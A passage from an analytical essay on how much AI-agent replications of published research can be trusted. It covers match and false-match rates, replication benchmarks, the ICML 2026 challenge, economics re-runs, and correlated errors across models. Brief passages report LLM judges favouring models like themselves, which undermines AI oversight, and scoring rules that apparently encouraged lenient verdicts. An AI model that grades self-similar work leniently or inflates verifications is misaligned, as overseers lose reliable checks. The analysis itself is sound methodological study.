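| 41% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 93% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 41% | 30% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 93% | 30% | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 93% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The bottom row shows roughly how well re-execution detects a bug in the authors' own script. A match raises belief only from 0.70 to 0.71. The false-match rate also rises if the tolerance is generous or if the agent tends to make the same mistakes as the paper's authors.

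The calculation so far treats every failure alike, which discards information. Suppose the agent gives up on 44% of papers, whether they are right or wrong. It matches 41% of right results and gets a different number for 15%; for wrong results, those figures are 5% and 51%. An unfinished run then leaves the probability that a result is right at its starting value of 0.70, while a finished run with a different number lowers it to 0.41. For someone who knows only that the run failed, the probability is 0.59, a weighted average of the two. In RECLAIM, only 76 of the 400 runs ended with the right experiment and a number outside the tolerance, and most of the other failures provide almost no evidence about the papers.

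### Base rates from human replications

The prior depends on what kind of repetition we mean. The reproduction rate of over 85% that Brodeur reported for economics and political science is too high to use as the prior that a result is "right" in the sense used here, because re-running code repeats any bug in it. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), a working paper from the same project, found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, even after setting aside minor problems such as missing packages. Some of those errors won't have changed a result, so a prior of 0.70 is probably a little pessimistic for leading journals in these fields.

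Checking whether a claim holds up on new data is a harder test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Independent reviewers checked each plan in advance, and the teams used the original materials where they could. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims (55.1%), no significant effect for 98, and a significant effect with an opposing pattern for 24. Counted by paper, the success rate was 49.3%.

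This rate differs from the prior because some real effects fail to replicate and a few nonexistent ones appear to replicate. The replications were large enough to detect an effect of the originally reported size almost every time, but published effects tend to be exaggerated because journals favour significant results. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A replication with the median sample of 545 participants would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

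The same replication success rate can imply a wide range for the share of claims that are true, depending on how often replications detect real effects. When there is no effect, a replication will still find a significant one in the right direction about 2.5% of the time. If replications detect 99% of real effects, a success rate of 55.1% implies that about 55% of the claims describe real effects. If they detect only 65%, the same success rate implies about 84%.

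Whether a replication fails also depends on how failure is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of success to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result was significant. If an original study is three standard errors from zero and an equally large replication finds no effect at all, the combined result is still 2.1 standard errors from zero, which counts as a success. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect. In Bayesian terms, the more lenient the measure, the higher both *s* and *f* are.

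*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call such a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. That's a fair objection to judgments about the state of social science. It doesn't affect the use of the rate here, because Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how many claims are right, whether or not that number is disappointing.

The probability that a claim is true after a failed replication depends on the prior. With the weaker of the two agents above, a failure lowers a prior of 0.50 to 0.38, but a prior of 0.85 only to 0.78. An organiser who treats failures as refutations will therefore be wrong most often about the most reliable literature.

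### Right results that stop reproducing

Replications of research on language models can also fail when the original result was correct, because the models have changed since. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains in current models. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted, and three had grown stronger. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT supplied were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely invented any.

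The 2023 result was correct for GPT-3.5, the model in use at the time. An agent that repeated the study on a current model would get a very different number, and would be wrong to report that the paper had an error. The guide for the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge needlessly increases the risk of this mistake. Hugging Face lets agents replace a closed model with an open one of similar class if the model isn't the paper's own contribution and the agent documents the change, but it doesn't require them to label the result as a reduced test.

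Even the same model may not return the same answers. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, attributes this to deliberate random sampling of words, silent updates by the provider, rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, and the routing of requests to different parts of a model. Researchers can often switch off the sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the other sources remain. Vilhuber concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's interface, and recommends treating a model's outputs as draws from a distribution. A replicator would then have to run the study several times and check whether the published number is a plausible draw, rather than whether one new number falls within 5% of it.

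### The experimenters' regress

Drawing a conclusion from a replication assumes that we can tell a competent replication from a botched one. The sociologist of science Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that in disputed cases we often can't. His best-known example is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that massive moving bodies produce. Around 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing. Weber could reply that their detectors weren't good enough, while they could argue that his must be faulty because it registered so many waves.

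The physicists could tell whether a detector was good only by knowing whether it gave the right answer, but they needed a good detector to know the right answer. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He argued that data alone can't break it, and that scientists escape it by negotiating whom to trust.

Tyner and colleagues observe that when an apparent replication disagrees with the original study, debate often turns to whether it was a replication at all, and they consider this reasonable. Their example is a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice depends on a theory about which feature of the stimulus mattered, and a critic who prefers another choice can dismiss the result.

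The main reply to Collins appeals to calibration. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, pointed out in the 1990s that Weber's critics had fed artificial pulses of known size into the detectors. Their analysis method detected these pulses better than Weber's did, which they could show without knowing whether any real waves had arrived. Collins answered that the test assumes an artificial pulse resembles a real wave closely enough, which a determined defender of Weber could deny.

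Calibration works better for computation than it did for gravitational waves, because more of a program is open to inspection. A replicator can reproduce a paper's baseline before trying the new method, or feed a scoring script a few answers whose correct score is obvious. To calibrate a whole agent, people can give it some results known to be right and others known to be wrong, then count how often it matches each kind, which gives *s* and *f* directly. Collins's objection then becomes a practical worry about whether the known cases resemble the papers the agent will check later.

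### Calibrating agents on claims that failed

Most replication benchmarks contain only results that reproduce, so they can measure *s* but not *f*. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) includes claims that did not replicate. It draws on 19 studies from the same research programme as Tyner and colleagues' project. For each study, a human team had registered a plan and a success criterion, tested the claim on new data, and reported whether the data met the criterion.

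The agent first extracts 24 pieces of information from the original paper and searches the web for suitable new data. It then writes a plan, runs the analysis, compares the output with the criterion, and decides whether the claim replicated. An LLM judge grades these steps at 1,568 checkpoints, using the human teams' documents as the reference. The agent gets the right data for the analysis even if its own search failed, which it usually did. The best search found at least one of the needed sources for 63% of the studies and every needed source for 16%.

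Nguyen and colleagues ran the same agent program with four OpenAI models. In the main test, the agent also had replication code, translated into Python where necessary.

| Model | Score for running the analysis (of 100) | Conclusions that agree with the human team (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3 | 13 |
| o3 | 96.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.6 | 7 |

The analysis ran about equally well with o3 and with GPT-5, but o3 got four more conclusions wrong, so a replication that runs well can still reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 agreed less with the human teams when Nguyen and colleagues made it write its own code.

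Raw agreement makes all four models look better than they are, though. One of the paper's tables lists 14 claims that met the replication criterion and five that didn't, but the text puts the counts at four that did and 15 that didn't. Three of the four models' scores are consistent with the table and not with the text. If the table is right, an agent that always answered "replicated" would agree with the human teams on 14 of the 19 claims, one fewer than GPT-5.

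GPT-5 did much better than this comparison suggests, because it made a different kind of mistake. Its scores imply that it rejected all five claims that had failed, but also four of the 14 that had succeeded. That makes *s* about 71% and *f* zero out of five.

Zero false matches on five wrong claims is weak evidence of a low false-match rate, because an agent with a rate of 45% would do as well about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%, an agent would need to produce no false matches on 59 wrong results. ReplicatorBench could not supply that many, since only 19 studies had the documentation it needed. All four models are also a generation or more out of date, so the benchmark is a better guide to how calibration should work than to what current agents can do.

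ReplicatorBench uses human replications as its standard, but those may be mistaken and need checking too. Known errors are a more reliable standard because it is clear exactly what is wrong with each paper. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) used known errors to build a benchmark for AI systems that look for errors in policy-evaluation papers. They report that eighteen months earlier, the best systems caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best systems caught five in six, and in July one model, Codex 5.6 Sol, caught 99% of the errors in cases with a single error each.

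If the 99% detection rate carried over to real papers, few wrong results would go undetected, and *f* would be close to zero for the errors the benchmark covers. Collins's objection about artificial pulses applies here too, because the benchmark can't show how common other kinds of error are. The 99% is also measured only on wrong papers, so a checker that flagged everything would score 100%. The false-alarm rate is therefore needed as well. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the accuracy of the flags with an older model, Codex 5.5.

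### Conflicting verdicts on the same ICML papers

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, held from 15 July to 2 August 2026, is an example of replication verdicts reached outside a benchmark, when nobody knows in advance which results are right. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), participants used coding agents to try to reproduce papers and published a logbook of each attempt, which an automated judge checked. One prize was for the best falsification.

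*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid's post on Hugging Face's blog, reports that the challenge's 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, from which the challenge had extracted 35,908 claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. At least one claim came out as falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because the authors hadn't released what the agents needed or the agents tested at too small a scale.

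The 23% is the share of ICML papers with at least one falsified claim, not the share that are wrong. Papers had about 16 claims each. If every claim were right and agents tested each one once, a 1.6% rate of false falsifications would still put about 23% of papers in this group. Likewise, the 51% is not the share of papers that are right, since a paper needs only one verified claim, perhaps a minor one, to count.

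The organisers, Salunkhe and colleagues, report that they told the judge to distrust each agent's assessment of its own work, and that they re-verified every claimed falsification. Abid says that some falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. Others held up, and authors whom the organisers contacted confirmed several and began corrections. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by filler tokens. In another case, the counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them.

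These are real errors in accepted papers, and peer review probably would not have caught many of them. Rechecking falsifications also guards against accusing authors unfairly. It does not catch false matches, because the people rechecking never see a wrong result that an agent has verified.

Some evidence suggests that false matches occurred. A commenter replying to a post by ProCreations, the participant in second place on the leaderboard, rebuilt the rankings from the public records. The commenter found 405 cases, in 240 papers, where a claim was marked verified in one logbook and an identically worded claim was marked falsified in another. The same judge, the language model GLM-5.2, had graded both. Other agents had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations' agents falsified.

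One of these disputes is about Corollary 5.6 of one paper, a mathematical statement that covers values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the statement failed there. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths, and the statement held. That agent also found a mismatch at 0.66, close to the boundary, but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge marked the claim as falsified in one logbook and verified in the other.

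As the commenter points out, neither verdict was a mistake by the judge, which was told to grade each logbook on the evidence it contained. Each verdict therefore applies only to the logbook, and anyone who wants to judge the paper has to compare the two experiments and notice that one of them never properly tested the disputed value. Much as Collins would predict, the second agent expected the statement to be true and so blamed the test for the awkward result.

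Counting matches and failures would not settle such cases. Suppose two independent agents test a claim, and one matches while the other fails. Both have the rates from the start of this section, and the prior is 0.70. If the agents match 41% of right results, the probability that the claim is right rises to 0.92, because their failures carry little weight. If they match 93%, it rises to 0.76. Both figures are misleading for Corollary 5.6, because a statement that fails only at its endpoint will pass every test in the interior. The false-match rate for those tests was therefore close to 100%, and a match was almost no evidence that the corollary was right. The false-match rate *f* depends on the particular test, and working it out requires someone to understand the claim.

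The scoring rules may have encouraged firm verdicts. A verified or falsified claim earned two points, a small-scale test one, and an inconclusive result none. The top two participants' agents together judged roughly 3,900 claims and found only 26 inconclusive. They verified 91% and 83% of their claims, while the best rate on RECLAIM was 41%. The challenge had easier claims on average, because RECLAIM fixes one central result per paper, and the participants may have used stronger models. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suspect that some verifications were lenient.

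### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

A larger trial has been run in economics, where conditions are better because the leading journals have required replication packages for years. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 packages from the five top-ranked general economics journals. The workflow first tries to reproduce the original calculations and compares the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

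A discrepancy here is a difference between what the workflow computes from the package and what the article or its online appendix reports. A single discrepancy puts an article among the 3,460, and the headline figure doesn't distinguish a rounding error in an appendix from a reversed finding. A top economics article and its appendix can easily report hundreds of numbers, so the arithmetic that inflated the ICML figure has a larger effect here. With 200 numbers per article, a false-alarm rate of 0.75% per number would flag 78% of flawless articles.

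Trials that check only main results give a very different impression. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that re-ran 92 political-science studies, 67 of which other researchers had already checked by hand. The workflow targeted at most three estimates per study and succeeded from start to finish for 87% of the studies. The rest failed because their materials were incomplete. Nearly every headline estimate in a literature can reproduce even if most of the articles contain a wrong number somewhere.

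A mismatch can come from an error by the workflow or by the authors. Schwartz and colleagues say they reproduce the published findings partly to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly. That is sensible, because they go on to speed up and extend the analyses and need to start from a correct version. But it is also a small case of the experimenters' regress. If a match shows that the workflow interpreted the code correctly, a mismatch may show that it didn't, and then the mismatch is no evidence against the article. Schwartz and colleagues also describe the work as ongoing, with the computing less complete for appendices than for the articles themselves.

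The 3,460 figure doesn't show how many of the discrepancies change a conclusion. Schwartz and colleagues address this by using a language model to evaluate whether the conclusions in a sample of the articles are stable. The nearest comparison, which gives a rough idea of the proportion, is a trial that Cowen (2026) quotes from *The Economist* in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The verification firm Refine took 100 random papers accepted by the top five journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them thoroughly, and a human reviewer looked over them for serious errors. The review raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other issues concerned interpretation or mismatches between tables and text.

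Together, the two figures show that a flag by itself is weak evidence of a grave error. Suppose that 10% of economics articles contain a grave error and that the workflow flags all of those, along with enough others to reach 78%. The chance that a flagged article has a grave error is then 0.10/0.78, or 13%, barely above the 10% chance before the check. This is only a rough bound, since Refine reviewed different articles and looked for errors that a re-run might not reveal. On the same assumption, the 22% of articles without a flag have no grave errors, so a check this sensitive is useful mainly for clearing articles.

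That use depends on the workflow missing almost nothing, and re-running the authors' package is a poor way to catch errors in the package itself. Schwartz and colleagues describe a finance study, Muravyev (2026), that did not rely on authors' packages. Its language-model pipeline reconstructed the main results of 1,328 articles from three journals using the underlying databases, then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original period. Using later data also tests whether a finding holds only in its original period. This approach produces more false failures, because a reconstruction can differ from the original for many reasons that don't indicate an error, and a finding can fade after publication.

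Schwartz and colleagues also tested how fragile the published estimates in 1,908 articles are by removing small amounts of data. In 963 of the articles, dropping a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change that large does not necessarily change the conclusion, because an estimate near zero can double or change sign after a tiny shift. If an article reports an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05, a move to −0.01 is a change of 200%, but there is still no detectable effect. If the estimate was the article's main finding, a change of the same percentage could overturn it.

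An agent can compute either change in seconds, but an editor needs to know which of the two cases applies. For the 3,460 flagged articles, a person or a program has to check each discrepancy against the article's argument before the flag can count for or against the article. Until the error rates of that check have been measured, premise 2 holds for only some of the verdicts that the mass re-runs produce. These are matches on tests that a wrong result would probably have failed, and failures in completed re-runs by agents that rarely fail to reproduce correct results.

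## Errors shared by the original and the replicator

Premise 3 is that the replicator does not share the original's errors. If it shares them, it will match a wrong result, and the match will look just like a real confirmation.

Unrelated errors seldom produce the same wrong number. The invented study reported 395 right answers out of 500. If a bug produced that figure and the replicator's code has a different bug, the replicator could get any of dozens of scores and would get exactly 395 only by luck. An exact match therefore rules out most independent errors. A generous tolerance removes this protection, since under RECLAIM's 5% rule any score from 376 to 414 would match.

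An exact match does not rule out a shared error. If both scoring scripts count empty answers as correct, and both score the same saved answers, both will print the same wrong result, 395. Reporting the result to ten decimal places would not expose the error.

### What correlation does to a match

Suppose the original and the replicator are each wrong with probability *e*, and their errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Both are wrong with probability

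*e*² + *r* · *e*(1 − *e*).

With *e* = 0.1, the chance that both are wrong is 1% at *r* = 0 and 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. Dividing by *e* gives the chance that the replicator is wrong when the original is, which rises from 10% to 55%. Multiplying this by the chance that the two wrong results match gives the false-match rate. Wrong results rarely match when the errors are unrelated, but they almost always match when both programs have the same bug.

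A correlation of one third can therefore produce a false-match rate of 0.40, if the original and the agent always get the same number when both are wrong. Suppose the prior probability that a result is right is 0.70, and the agent matches 93% of right results. By Bayes' rule, raising the false-match rate from 0.05 to 0.40 lowers the probability that a matched result is right from 0.98 to 0.84. Out of 1,000 papers, the agent would confirm 120 wrong ones instead of 15.

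Adding more agents helps less than it seems to. The average of *N* independent checks has 1/*N* of the variance of a single check, but if every pair has correlation *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. The effective number of checks, meaning how many fully independent checks would do as well, is therefore

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

Ten agents at *r* = 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents. This effective number stays below 1/*r*, or about 1.5, no matter how many agents are added. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this value of *r* between runs of the same small model on two-option questions. When they increased the number of agents from 5 to 40, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

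### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986 whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Some students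 had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They ran 23 models in five agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and had each model write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents got the original specification and 15 worked examples. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests.

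Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million random tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a few kinds of bugs that recurred across languages and agent programs.

The largest family of errors came from a mistake in geometry. It affected two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

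Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of programs and took the majority answer on each test. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests, over half of all the failures. Without it, the programs would have failed about 173 tests each on average. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. No trio failed more than 419 tests, and the trios that failed any averaged about 416. These totals fit a single block of 419 tests that 18 of the 48 programs got wrong. On that block, a program picked at random is wrong 38% of the time and a trio 31%.

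The same numbers give a rough false-match rate. If one of those 18 programs were a published study's code, and the replicator's program were picked at random from the other 47, the replicator would repeat the mistake 36% of the time, close to the 0.40 used above. The rate would depend heavily on the choice of agent, though, because none of the 11 Codex programs failed a test.

### Ambiguous papers

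The specification requires a circle that contains the points, so it did not cause the circle mistake. A smaller group of bugs did come from ambiguity in the specification. It doesn't define how to measure a certain angle, and two readings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic give different answers near a threshold because the specification also requires a tolerance when comparing numbers. Programs that followed one reading were counted as failures only because the reference program followed the other.

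A replicator relies on the paper to specify the analysis. If the paper leaves out a detail, several agents may fill the gap in the same wrong way. When the agents in Kohler and colleagues' study had to guess how a paper coded party membership, Claude Code guessed wrong and GPT-5.4 guessed right. If both had made the same wrong guess, their matching results would have made a correct paper look wrong.

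Ambiguity can also produce false matches, especially if an AI wrote the original code. Suppose the invented paper says only that the team "compared answers with the key", and a language model wrote the scoring script. The paper doesn't specify how to score blank answers, so a replicator that runs the same model may well handle them the same way. A precise paper can also lead to false matches, because if it spells out a faulty formula, every replicator that follows the text faithfully will reproduce the fault.

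A clearer paper removes one source of shared error but not all of them. A replicator told to follow the stated method has no reason to ask whether that method is correct, so someone else has to check it.

### Correlated errors across models

The missile experiment covers a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. On average, 66% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure was 72% for inputs at the limits of what a problem allows.

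A majority vote among three solutions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, the gains were less than 30% of that benchmark. The best pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that the stronger model reached alone.

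Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored its layout. This is mildly reassuring for replication, because when two programs share a fault but give different outputs, the difference might lead someone to look for the cause.

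Question-answering tests show how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, two models that both missed a question picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies sometimes agreed closely too. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

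In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the risk of shared errors in replication, because they offer only a few wrong answers, while a regression coefficient can take any value. They don't exaggerate it when the verdict is a choice between "reproduced" and "not reproduced".

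Researchers have calculated how many independent judges a panel of LLM judges is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that labels products for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses the most recent models and asks them which of two answers is better.

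| Panel | Checkers | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Small models from different families (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
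| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number describes averages, and it can understate the risk that every checker is wrong at once. For example, three agents might each be wrong half the time, with the errors of every pair independent and therefore uncorrelated. All three are never wrong together if the number of wrong agents is always even, but they are all wrong a quarter of the time if that number is always odd.

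Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in real data. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on about 2%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that there are some questions every model gets wrong for a common reason. An organiser could not discover those questions by adding more models.

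### Do stronger models share more errors?

If errors become more correlated as models become more capable, better agents alone will not fix the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 130 models, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracy. It also found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that grades a replication could therefore make the same mistake as the original and the replicator.

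*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of expert services, offers a possible explanation. It assumes that progress removes errors peculiar to one model faster than errors that models share, and relies on the two studies above to support this assumption.

The main objection is that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard. The statisticians Eckhardt and Lee worked out this effect for software in 1985. If programs fail independently on any given input, but the failure rate varies between inputs, two programs fail together with probability *e*² plus the variance of that rate, where *e* is its average. Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time on 90 papers and 82% of the time on 10 hard ones. Their average error rate is 10% and their errors correlate at 0.64, even though they share no misconception.

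Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed the data sets that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the adjustment hides the shared error it should measure. When Jo and colleagues added more varied models to the data, correlations among the original ones reappeared.

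This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether to believe a match. A shared error is just as misleading whether it comes from one model family's misconception or from the difficulty of the question. Using a different model can help with the misconception, but it may not help with a question that is hard for everyone.

The recent evidence is mixed. The three models in the last row of the table were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy on the same questions, and their errors correlated at 0.20 on average. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, as measured by the weaker models, the correlation among strong models barely changed on that data set.

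Wrong answer keys could explain part of the increase. If judges each misjudged 4% of cases independently, and the key was also wrong in 4% of cases, their measured accuracy would be about 92%. Their measured errors would correlate at about 0.46, because judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors on their ten open-weight judges and found little change, but those judges make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter.

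Programming tests avoid much of this problem because people can read the code and identify the bug. On these tests, Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend. Stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker models shared. The researchers did not test the very strongest models.

So it is not settled whether correlation rises with capability. Even if it does, joint errors can become rarer. Based on the figures from Hossain and colleagues, two of the weaker judges are both wrong about 16% of the time, and two of the stronger ones about 5%. But when one judge is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 47% for the weaker judges to 60% for the stronger ones. When two strong judges agree, the probability that their verdict is right rises only from 92% to 95%, whereas it would rise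 to 99% if the judges were independent.

### When varied evidence counts for more

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis better than repeated evidence of the same kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, an instrument either is reliable and always reports the truth, or is a randomiser and gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is.

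If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.50, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument randomly reports "positive" 20% of the time, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.69. A second positive report raises it to 0.84 if it comes from a different instrument, but to 0.88 if it comes from the same one. The same instrument gives more support here because an unreliable instrument would report two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so consistent reports are evidence that the instrument is reliable. In general, a second positive report gives more support when it comes from the same instrument if the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable instrument reports "negative", exceeds one half.

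François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. A biased source gives the same answer every time, so a second report from it adds nothing. In the example, a second report from the same instrument would leave the probability at 0.69, and a report from a different instrument would clearly be better evidence. But Claveau's analysis did not fully restore the old principle, because it also showed that when sources are partly independent, more independence does not always bring more confirmation.

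AI replicators make both random and systematic errors. If an agent picks the wrong row of a table on one run, it may pick the right one on the next, so repeating the run is informative, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. But an agent that always counts blanks as correct is a biased source, so a hundred runs provide no more evidence than one. Premise 3 concerns systematic errors.

Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account is more useful for choosing the next check. In his account, a new test adds relevant variety if it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results that the earlier tests could not. In the invented study, one rival explanation is that the scorer gives credit for blank answers. Giving the scorer a sheet of empty answers can rule that out in seconds, while running another company's agent might not rule it out at all.

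### Making the checks more independent

The easiest thing to change is the instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten runs of one model different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but helps more if the person reconsiders from a different premise. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when it called for unconventional solutions. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises the account of a team in a recent protein-design competition, which reported that a separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared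 assumptions.

Using another model family usually helps more. The correlation between errors fell from 0.68 to 0.40 among the small models that Begin and colleagues tested, and from 0.53 to 0.34 in *SynthAVE*. But Hossain and colleagues found no benefit among leading models, where the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to a six-model panel made the errors more independent, raising the effective number of models from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best models. Weak models would be even less useful for replication because they often fail to finish it.

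An organiser could instead choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that predicts independent errors. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and compressed the answers in pairs, because two answers with similar patterns compress well together. After removing the similarity due only to character frequencies, they compared the remaining similarity with the models' errors on ten benchmarks.

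Models that differed more on this measure made fewer shared errors on all ten, though the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether panels chosen using this measure perform better. Their result is a reason not to assume that two models are independent just because their reports read differently.

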